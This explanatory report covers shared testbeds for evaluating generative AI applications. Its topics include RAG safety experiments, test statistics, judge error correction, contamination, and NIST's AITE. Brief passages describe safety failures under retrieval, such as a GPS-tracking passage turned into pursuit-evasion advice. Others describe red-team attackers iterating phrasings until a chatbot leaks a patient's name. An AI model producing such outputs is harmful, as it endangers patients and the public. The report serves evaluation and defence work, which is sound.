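# Public and Shared Testbeds for Evaluating Third-Party Generative AI Applications

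## Shared testbeds and the applications they test

A shared testbed is a facility, a body of test data, a method or an arrangement that many organisations can use to have generative AI applications assessed. Governments, non-profits, companies and volunteer communities run them. An application is a product or service built on a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Hospitals, banks and public agencies buy or build such applications, and many lack the staff, test data or impartiality to test them well alone.

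### A hospital chatbot, layer by layer

A hospital might give its staff a chatbot for questions about internal guidelines. A nurse asks it for the highest safe dose of an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys. Software screens the question and removes the patient's name. A retrieval component then selects a few passages from the hospital's guidelines. The application gives the model those passages, the question, and the builder's standing instructions to answer only from the passages, name the guideline and never guess a dose. The model writes an answer, and another filter checks it before the nurse reads it and acts. Engineers call this combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG is common, and 13 of the 17 applications in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which describes a testing pilot in Singapore, used it.

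The layers below follow those in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). This report adds users to those layers.

| Layer | Its job in the hospital chatbot | What can go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Writes the answer | Invents a dose that no passage contains |
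| Instructions | Hold the model to the guidelines | Loose wording lets the model fill gaps from its training |
| Document retrieval | Finds the relevant passages | Returns last year's guideline, or the one for children |
| Filters | Remove patients' names, stop harmful answers | Block a legitimate question about overdoses |
| Tools | Look up the duty roster, calculate a dose by weight | Take a weight in pounds for one in kilograms |
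| Users | Read the answer and act on it | Skip the usual check because the answer looks official |

Goh, Khoo and colleagues, who test chatbots at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, write in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) that most safety testing concerns only the first row. This matters because a safe model does not reliably stay safe when it is built into an application.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Another model marked each answer as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven gave unsafe answers much more often when they had the documents. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents explain only a small part of the increase. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and with those sets Llama-3-8B still gave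 unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit.

In a later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) removed the search step and gave the documents directly to five open models, so that a poor search could not make a model look safer than it was. All five gave unsafe answers most often when one of the documents contained the harmful information. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked that information, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often, while two still gave them more often. The models were safest of all with random harmless documents, so a longer input is not enough to cause the problem. Qwen-2.5-7B ranked third of five for safety without documents but last when the documents contained the harmful information,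 so a safety ranking of models tested on their own may not hold once they are used in an application.

Both experiments used automated judges and mostly small models that are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to a current frontier model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results barely changed in the 2025 experiment. The need to test the combination still applies.

Hospital staff rarely ask chatbots for dangerous instructions, though, and routine failures are more likely. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave staff of a 2,000-bed public hospital in Southeast Asia access to guidelines, drug information and rosters. The pharmacy moved its data from spreadsheets to PDF files, which the chatbot could not parse, so it answered drug questions with an attachment. The agency in charge of the hospital's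 IT began to vet every upload, and updates fell behind. Then the hospital changed its roster software, and the chatbot could not connect to the new system, so it could no longer provide the information staff looked up most. The hospital shut the chatbot down in February 2025, after finding that staff underused it and that other systems already did part of its work. The product dated from a 2020 pilot and may not have used a generative model, but a generative chatbot would depend on the same files, approvals and connections. Testing a foundation model would not have found these faults, and testing the whole application on launch day would have missed the ones that arose later.

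### The parts of a test

Every test of such a system has five parts: an input, the system under test, a judge that decides whether each output passes, a metric that adds up the verdicts, and a threshold that the metric must reach. IMDA compares the arrangement to a school exam, with a question paper, a grader, a grading scale and a passing mark. For the hospital, pharmacists might write 150 questions with reference answers from the current guidelines. The tester feeds them to the chatbot, a second group of pharmacists marks the answers, and the metric is the share that are both correct and supported by the guideline they cite. The hospital might demand 98%. (IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, while admitting that there is no magic number.)

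Goh and colleagues want to test the entire application as a black box, through a single programming interface, because that is how users encounter it. IMDA also starts with the whole application but adds tests of its separate components, since an application can retrieve the wrong documents and still answer correctly by chance, and may then fail on other questions.

A judge must assess an application's responses against the deployer's requirements. Goh and colleagues describe a shop's refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A general safety classifier would pass a kind and harmless reply, but the shop may have decided that its chatbot should not respond to such messages at all. IMDA rejects a universal threshold because an application for medical diagnosis needs more accuracy than one for general customer enquiries, so each organisation must set its own. Deployers must first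 choose which risk to test, and those in the Singapore pilot most often chose inaccuracy.

### The parties, and two meanings of "third party"

Up to six parties are involved in testing the hospital's chatbot. A model developer trains the foundation model. An application builder, perhaps a small software firm, adds the other layers and sells the result. The hospital, as the deployer, puts the chatbot into use and is responsible for it. An outside tester, a person or firm that neither built nor deployed the chatbot, may examine it. A host runs the testbed. A regulator may observe, set conditions or stay uninvolved. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a hospital builds its own chatbot.

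"Third party" causes confusion because people use it for both the maker of an application and its tester. A third-party application comes from an organisation other than the one that runs the testbed or relies on the result. For example, a software firm's chatbot is a third-party application to a hospital that relies on the test results, even if the firm runs all the tests itself. A hospital that builds its own chatbot and hires a firm to test it has a third-party tester but not a third-party application. The Singapore pilot required the tester to be a different organisation from the one that had built or deployed the application.

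### What makes a testbed shared

Organisations can share four things. The first is an environment in which to run the application, such as a mock hospital with invented patients and staff accounts. The second is test data, which the host may withhold from those whose systems it tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this for models, according to its *AITE Overview*. The third is a method, so that testers examining different chatbots do comparable work. The fourth is access to people, either professional testers or members of the public reached through a bug bounty, which is an offer to pay outsiders for flaws they find and document.

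Engineers often use "testbed" more narrowly. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), which is mainly about robots and industrial controllers, defines a testbed as experimental infrastructure set up for a class of systems. That definition covers only the shared environment. The wider sense fits generative AI applications better, because several of the programmes a hospital could join offer no infrastructure.

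A shared testbed differs from a benchmark, an audit, certification and internal testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules for comparing systems, and a testbed may contain several benchmarks or none. In an audit, an auditor examines a product or an organisation against stated criteria, often through documents and interviews, and gives an opinion. Test results can serve as evidence for that opinion. Certification is a formal statement by some body that a product meets a standard, and a testbed can produce results without either the statement or the standard. A company's internal testing may use the same questions as a shared testbed and be just as good, but other organisations cannot use it. GovTech's Litmus is internal testing by this definition, because it is a central platform on which the agency's own product teams can test their applications. It would become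 a shared testbed once other organisations could test their applications on it.

An open-source toolkit is harder to classify. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, offers a free one called Moonshot, which contains benchmarks, automated judges and tools for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Moonshot counts as a shared testbed because it shares data and a method. But sharing tools does not by itself make testing independent. If a software firm downloads Moonshot and tests its own chatbot on its own computers, the hospital still has to trust the firm's report of the result.

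A public leaderboard ranks systems by their scores on a common test and shares data, method and results. It qualifies as a shared testbed if builders can enter whole applications. A leaderboard that ranks only bare models can help the hospital decide which model to shortlist, but even for that its rankings need to be used with care, given Qwen's fall from third to last.

AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) describes a programme that supplies no software but counts as a shared testbed because it offers introductions to testers and common guidance. It is not a sandbox in the security engineering sense of a closed environment for running untrusted programs, because the tester works in its own environment or the deployer's. Nor is it a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised programme in which a firm develops or tests a product with a regulator under agreed terms, and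 taking part does not lead to regulatory approval.

### Why share, and the first objection

The plainest reason is cost. Someone has to write the questions, find experts to settle the right answers, and build and check the judge, and most of that expense comes before the first application is tested. For a pilot on two chatbots, Goh and colleagues assembled 1,600 basic prompts and, by applying attack templates to them, another 33,600 harder ones. Suppose a test costs F to prepare and c to run once, and that a share s of the preparation is useful to everyone while the rest is peculiar to each application. An organisation alone pays F + c. With n organisations sharing, each pays

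sF/n + (1 − s)F + c.

In an invented example, ten hospitals each face a preparation cost of $100,000 and a running cost of $5,000, so each pays $105,000 alone. If 80% of the preparation is common to all ten, sharing it cuts each hospital's cost to $33,000. If only 20% is common, each pays $87,000, and the figure would stay above $85,000 however many hospitals joined. The cost argument for sharing therefore depends mainly on s, which reflects how alike the applications are.

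Expertise is scarce as well. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, whom the AI Verify Foundation quotes on its sandbox page, says that running tests and computing numbers was easy compared with knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them. His firm sells that knowledge, so he has a reason to stress its difficulty, but a hospital that tests one chatbot a year will still find it expensive to acquire. Common tests also let buyers compare products. NIST (2026) promises model providers that they will learn how they perform relative to others on the same data and metrics, and a hospital choosing between three chatbots would want the same comparison. Finally, the hospital cannot easily check a seller's account of its own product. The seller chose the questions and had every reason to choose ones that its chatbot could answer.

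One objection to shared testbeds is that applications differ too much for common tests, and the Singapore pilot supports it. Testers there rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. They did not use them to check answers drawn from a deployer's internal knowledge base, which is the kind of answer the hospital chatbot gives. The testing firm Softserve used historical data to test a summariser of medical reports at Changi General Hospital. IMDA recommends core benchmarks for some common risks but none for biased decisions or data leakage, because it considers both too dependent on context. NIST seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the US standards body ANSI, describes a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying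 on one-size-fits-all tests.

The objection is right about test questions but much weaker against the other things that organisations share. Two hospitals with different dosing protocols need different answer keys, but they can share the procedure for writing them, the attacks used to extract patients' names, and the testing firm. The more closely a test fits one hospital's chatbot, the less useful its score is for comparing that chatbot with another hospital's, so tailoring a testbed to meet the objection removes part of the reason for sharing it.

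Singapore's programmes have moved towards tests tailored to each application. In 2023 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox to develop a common language for evaluation, a body of knowledge about testing, and new benchmarks. According to *Singapore*, a briefing on the launch by the law firm Baker McKenzie, each use case was to bring together a model developer, an application developer and an outside tester, with regulators taking part. The draft catalogue of tests released with the sandbox, AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023), covered language models and expressly left out other tests specific to applications. The February 2025 pilot instead paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms and required them to test the application. It became the standing Global AI Assurance Sandbox on 7 July 2025. IMDA published version 1.0 of its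 Starter Kit in January 2026, and the AI Verify Foundation has announced a programme to accredit testers. In the United States, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which opened in July 2026, uses hidden data and common scoring but tests models rather than applications.

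## What a test result can guarantee

Suppose the firm that built the hospital chatbot announces that the chatbot "passed an independent safety test". The hospital's managers must decide whether to switch it on, and official guidance may not help them interpret the result. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its best-practice document for evaluators.

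### Six claims behind "it passed"

The announcement could stand for any of six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A failure exists | One documented case: the input, the output, the version and settings, and an expert's confirmation that the answer is wrong |
| The failure rate in a defined population is below a bound | A random sample from that population, the number of trials and failures, and the judge's error rates |
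| One system did better than another on the same test | Both systems' results on every question, under the same conditions |
| The tester ran the test honestly | A plan that predates the test, complete logs, and a list of every run, including abandoned ones |
| The tester was competent | The tester's record on systems with known faults |
| The application meets a legal requirement | The text of the rule, facts that match its terms, and a decision by whoever has authority to apply it |

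The easiest thing for a test to establish is that a failure exists. One reproduced case is enough, and no number of clean runs refutes it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this asymmetry. If a procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of that failure by about 100, while a clean run barely changes them.

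A failure can be hard to reproduce because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes an experiment that sent models the same prompts repeatedly. About 5.5% of runs failed even at temperature zero, the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. If a prompt fails at that rate, a tester who runs it 20 times has a 32% chance of seeing no failures.

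It is hard to tell from a test result whether a company has been honest. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. A company can also mislead by choosing which genuine results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, let providers test several private variants at once without having to release them. Allowing this would also make a test of applications unreliable. A chatbot that fails on 1% of questions has a 22% chance of answering 150 random ones without a failure. If its builder can take the test five times with fresh questions and publish only the best run, the chance that the published run has no failures rises to 71%. The testbed's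 host therefore has to register every attempt.

An honest tester may still be unskilled. The most direct evidence of skill is how well the tester does on a chatbot with planted faults, and accreditation may replace some of that evidence. Legally, a test result is at most evidence, and only where the rule depends on something the test measured.

### From "it passed" to "it is safe to deploy"

The hospital's managers mostly care about the failure rate in use. To get there from a pass, they need five premises:

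1. The version that the tester examined is the version that staff will use.
2. The test inputs represent the questions that staff will ask.
3. The judge marks the answers correctly.
4. The trials are numerous enough and independent of each other.
5. Nothing relevant changes afterwards.

Even then, we can conclude only that failures will be rare. Whether they are rare enough depends on how much harm a failure does, and a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong canteen opening time. Kaur calculates that a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts with even odds that the system is unsafe, should require 915 trials without a failure to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Telling 0.1% from 0.05% would take about 9,200.

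The premise about versions fails more easily for an application than for a model, because an application has more parts. The private variants on Chatbot Arena show that a tested model need not be the one customers get. The hospital chatbot's builder might also edit its standing instructions after the test, or the tester might have used a staging copy with older guidelines. A result should identify the version of every layer, which is difficult if the foundation model runs on its developer's servers and the developer updates it without changing its name.

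Representative inputs are even harder to get. Kaur compared the prompts in two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to one another and under 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. Because the real queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, as they are meant to. But a clean result on one population of inputs puts no limit on failures in another unless something links the two. Suppose the hospital's tester asks 300 questions about adult doses, finds no errors, and concludes that the error rate is below 1%. If one real question in ten concerns a child, and the chatbot gets all of those wrong, the error rate in use could be nearly 11%.

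The best remedy is to draw test questions at random from questions nurses have asked. Before launch there are none, so pharmacists have to make them up, and they will probably write tidier questions than a nurse would type during a night shift.

### How much a clean run proves

If an application fails on a share p of questions and the tester draws n of them at random, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

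(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. A surgeon with 30 complication-free operations could still have a complication rate near 10%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 10,000 chats |
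|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases, so even a run with no failures would have been compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Similarly, the hospital's pass mark of 98% does not guarantee 98% accuracy. A perfect score on its 150 questions is barely enough to show that the chatbot gets at least 98% of such questions right, and a score of exactly 98%, with three errors, is compatible with a true error rate as high as slightly over 5%. To be confident of 98% accuracy, the hospital must set a higher pass mark or ask many more questions.

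Testers will miss this if they use the textbook formula for error bars. It gives a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials, so the standard error is zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on this formula are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval over the exact method used for the table above, which it considers too cautious, but Kaur recommends the exact method. The choice hardly matters for a run with no failures, because a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely also gives 0.99% after 300 trials.

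By the same arithmetic, a figure in the pilot's own report is wrong. In a guest essay there, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per risk category. The chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss such a failure is 0.9999^10,000, or 36.8%, so the chance of catching it is only about 63%. Reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. The mistake may have arisen because a tester should expect one failure, on average, in 10,000 prompts. AI Verify Foundation published the essay as an argument against brute-force testing, and the correct figure strengthens that argument.

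Clean runs on ordinary test sets can still provide useful evidence about common failures, such as an outdated guideline, but almost none about very rare ones. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts should shift the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 14, but towards 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Where a category of harm might occur once in 100,000 questions, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence rather than building ever larger benchmarks.

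*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query will produce a failure, instead of recording only whether it did. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. These forecasts depend on the trend continuing and on later queries coming from the same population, so the method reduces the number of trials needed but doesn't make them more representative.

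### Ten versions of one question

The bound also depends on the trials being independent, and test questions often are not. A tester might write 30 templates, such as "What is the highest safe dose of [drug] for a patient with failing kidneys?", and fill each with ten drugs to get 300 prompts. If the chatbot misreads one version of a template, it will probably misread others, so the ten answers from that template carry less information than answers to ten unrelated questions.

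Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intra-class correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance in results that lies between groups. It is 0 if versions of a template are no more alike than any other questions, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With m versions of each template, the effective sample size is

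n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If a set of 300 prompts contains ten versions of each question, and results across those versions have a correlation of 0.5, the set counts as about 55 independent prompts (300/5.5). After a run with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 5% instead of 1%. At 10,000 chats a day, up to about 500 failures a day could go unnoticed, instead of 100.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for a clean run is only a rough method, and that modeling the correlation directly is better. The beta-binomial model Kaur suggests gives an upper bound of 3.4% for the same figures. The two methods give corrections of different sizes, but under both, the 300 prompts provide much weaker evidence than 300 independent prompts would.

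The correlation between results on related questions varies widely from test to test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 for versions of school mathematics problems that a small model solved. Scores on 100 problems from ten templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, against 2.7 for 100 problems from 100 templates. Error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only about half the time when they ignored the templates. For programming tasks from the same software project, the typical correlation was only 0.034. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a similar spread in two reading tests with several questions on each passage. Accounting for which questions shared a passage tripled the standard error on one test and raised it by a tenth on the other.

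The host of a shared testbed could use past entrants' results to tell the next hospital how many templates to write, which the hospital could not work out alone. The correlation in a test with few templates cannot be estimated reliably from that test, but it can be estimated from earlier results. On the programming benchmark, Qiu used the published results of ten randomly chosen systems to predict how much noise there would be in a typical later system's result if its tasks came from fewer projects. The predictions were within 3% of the measured median as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

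Asking the same question several times is an extreme case of the same problem. Repetition is useful because one run can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 answers for only 92.5% of prompts. But repeating a question does not add a new one to the test, so a report has to count questions and answers separately. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a harmful response. That supports a failure rate of about 1.2% of prompts. Users receive individual responses, but the failure rate per response cannot be calculated because the card omits the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

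### When the judge is wrong

Every figure so far takes the judge's verdicts as correct. Two numbers describe how far a judge falls short of that. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of good answers that it passes. If q is the share of answers that the judge flags, the true failure rate is

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen devised this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and the chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The judge flags 160 of the wrong answers and 294 (3%) of the 9,800 good ones. The observed failure rate is therefore 4.54%, although the true rate is 2%, and nearly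 two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

This judge should flag about nine answers in 300 even if the chatbot never makes a mistake, and the chance that it flags none is about 1 in 9,000. A hospital that receives a perfect score from this judge should therefore suspect that the judge has stopped working, or that its error rates on these answers differ from those measured earlier.

Those error rates are also estimates, and the correction is sensitive to them. An observed rate of 4.54% would mean a true rate of 0.7% if the true specificity were 0.96, but 3.3% if it were 0.98. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, pharmacists would have to mark about 1,100 good answers by hand, several times the size of the test. Lee and colleagues provide confidence intervals that include this uncertainty and a way to divide the marking between good and bad answers that reduces the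 total needed.

Running an LLM judge repeatedly does not correct its errors, because a judge that rates an answer wrongly tends to do so every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model gave as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every application on a shared testbed saves work, but it can rank applications wrongly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge, Mistral Large, mark two models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler then computed the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models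 produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The same thing could happen to two hospital chatbots if one wrote in a style that the judge found harder to mark. The host therefore needs some human marking for each application, however many hospitals join.

### Comparing two systems

A comparison can be fairer than an absolute score, since both systems answer the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question before calculating the error. If the same questions are hard for both chatbots, that shared difficulty cancels out. When the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of questions would.

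Upper bounds from failure-free tests are unsuitable for comparing applications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is pessimistic, and that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism and can make comparisons incoherent. A chatbot with 100 failure-free trials has an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate and one with 300 has a bound of 1%, but the only known difference between them is the number of trials.

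*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those. If only the hospital's 150 questions matter, the only uncertainty is whether the chatbot would answer them the same way again. If they stand for thousands of similar questions, the result also depends on which 150 the pharmacists happened to write, so the interval must be wider. In tests of 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its product won the test when a buyer had no good reason to expect it to do better in use.

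Keller and colleagues propose generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but not among AI evaluators. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from a common distribution. The evaluator estimates the abilities and difficulties together from every system's answers to every question. On the three benchmarks in their report, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals. The method suits a shared testbed, which collects many systems' answers to the same questions.

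The statistical model also separates two kinds of variation that an average score doesn't show. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which the tested models scored about 83%. On one set, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, the questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models more often answered the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The difference would matter to the hospital because a chatbot that always fails on the same few drugs may be missing a document, while one that fails occasionally on every drug needs a check on each answer.

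The narrower intervals require extra assumptions about the questions, and only some of these can be checked against the data. Generalized accuracy also applies only to questions like those in the test, so if the pharmacists left out questions about children, no statistical model can make up for the omission.

### When someone chooses the inputs

All of these bounds describe an average over random questions, so even a correct bound doesn't limit how often an attacker who chooses the questions can make the chatbot fail. Suppose that one phrasing in a million makes the hospital chatbot reveal a patient's name. A test with 300 random phrasings has a 0.03% chance of finding one that does. An attacker can start from a phrasing that almost works, study the reply, adjust, and try again, perhaps with software that does this thousands of times an hour. Once the attacker finds a phrasing that works,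 it may work nearly every time, and anyone who reads about it can use it too.

When testers attack the chatbot themselves, they must count each attack campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. An expert may send a hundred messages, but each is based on the reply to the last, so they are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed population. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way to misuse these statistics in the evaluator's favour. Each new trial needs a different person who shares no knowledge with the earlier testers. If five campaigns all fail to break the chatbot, the 95% upper bound on the next one's chance of success is 45%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 failed campaigns with no successes, and it applies only to attackers with the same skill, tools and time.

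A failed attack is stronger evidence of safety if the attackers are good at telling weak systems from strong ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If a team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones fails to break a system, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of 9. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, they rise by a factor of only 1.5. The attack success rates that companies like to publish cannot distinguish the two teams. To weigh a red-teaming firm's clean report, the hospital would need to know how often the firm breaks chatbots with known weaknesses and how often it reports breaking sound ones. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build reference models to measure the first rate but almost never publish the result.

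### After the test

The premise that nothing changes is false for most applications within months. A new file format and new roster software broke the Southeast Asian hospital's chatbot. Attackers also learn, so an application can become less secure even if it stays the same. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and presents it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. In a March 2026 report on deployed systems, NIST researchers also describe a growing need for monitoring, though they call evaluation before deployment valuable.

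Monitoring can use the same mathematics. If a pharmacist marks ten randomly chosen live answers a day, the hospital has 300 trials after a month, all from real questions to the version that staff use. But nurses have already read the answers by the time the pharmacist marks them. The hospital must also restart the count whenever someone changes a layer of the application. If it collects 150 clean answers before an update and 150 after, only the last 150 are trials of the new version.

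## Hidden test data and common scoring

The pharmacists' 150 questions are most useful while the chatbot's builder has not seen them. Once they circulate, some of the questions or their answers may end up in the data a developer uses to train the next foundation model, a problem engineers call contamination. A chatbot built on that model can then recall answers it would otherwise have had to work out, so its score rises without any improvement in its ability.

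Suppose a system's true accuracy is a, a share k of the questions has leaked, and the system answers leaked questions correctly with probability r. Its expected score is

a + k(r − a).

A chatbot with a true accuracy of 70% that has memorised 30% of the questions scores 79%, higher than an uncontaminated chatbot whose true accuracy is 75%. Making the test longer narrows the error bars but does not correct the inflated score if the same share of the questions has leaked.

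An application can pick up the answers without being trained on them. Its builder might load the published questions into the chatbot's document store, or a chatbot with web search might find the answer key during the test. The usual defence is sequestered data, which the host never shows to those whose systems it tests. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, keeps its questions private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. NIST has built its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) around sequestered data.

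### How AITE works

A data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. In the early phases, NIST will choose among these offers based on how easy each is to add and how much impact it would have, according to its July road map (NIST, 2026). NIST then publishes a specification that describes the data and the scoring formula. A model provider accepts a participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's programming interface. Submissions wait in a first-come, first-served queue.

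NIST gives the model each item with a prompt, compares the output with a reference label, and computes the score. It estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating the score on many random resamples of the results. A public leaderboard shows the model's name, dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty. The data provider learns how leading models perform on its data without running an evaluation. In the Q&A for its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST commits to protecting both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for unclassified material that needs safeguarding.

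AITE launched with three image-analysis tests and results from one model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". That model was still the only entry in NIST's *AITE Test Results* in mid-August 2026, the month the evaluation period was due to begin. Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column below follows from NIST's formulas.

| Test | Items | The model's task | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking at the images |
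|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Give the probabilities that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22 |
| Human genome | 10,000 | Decide whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) | 0.01 or 1, depending on the version of the formula |

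Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. NIST (2026) defines the score as the average squared difference between the model's three probabilities and the reference probabilities. The example model did worse than a program that ignores the image and always answers "one third each", which scores 2/9, or about 0.22, at worst. It also did worse than guessing on the genome test, where NIST (2026) averages two error rates. A program that always answers "all correct" gets 100% on one and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%.

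The public safety score is harder to read. In its specification NIST (2026) counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that 1% of cases are events, which gives a raw cost of

0.01 × (miss rate) + 19.8 × (false-alarm rate).

A program that always answers "no" has a raw cost of 0.01. NIST divides by 0.01 to normalise the cost, so this program scores 1, but the results page does not show whether its figures are raw or normalised. If 0.0688 is the raw cost, the example model did about seven times worse than always answering "no". If it is the normalised cost, the model missed about 7% of events and raised no false alarms, since even one would have added at least 0.66. Common scoring makes models comparable with each other, but a buyer also needs to know what a useless model would score. Common scoring also sets one weight for each kind of error. A hospital would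 probably reverse NIST's weights, because overlooking an overdose is worse than checking a safe dose twice.

NIST plans to add tests and models in four phases, with very few in the first, a small number in the second, a large number in the third and continued growth in the fourth. It eventually aims to have hundreds of tasks. For now, NIST warns that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and that it does not endorse any product in its reports. All three tests measure skill at a task, so a good score would not be evidence that a model is safe, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes AITE as focused on safety analysis.

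### What a version for applications would need

AITE tests models. The road map uses the phrase "AI application tests", but the phrase apparently refers to tests of a particular use of a model, such as checking genome data. The source file for NIST's overview page contains a disabled menu entry for "application results" next to the working one for "component results", so NIST may have considered testing whole applications too.

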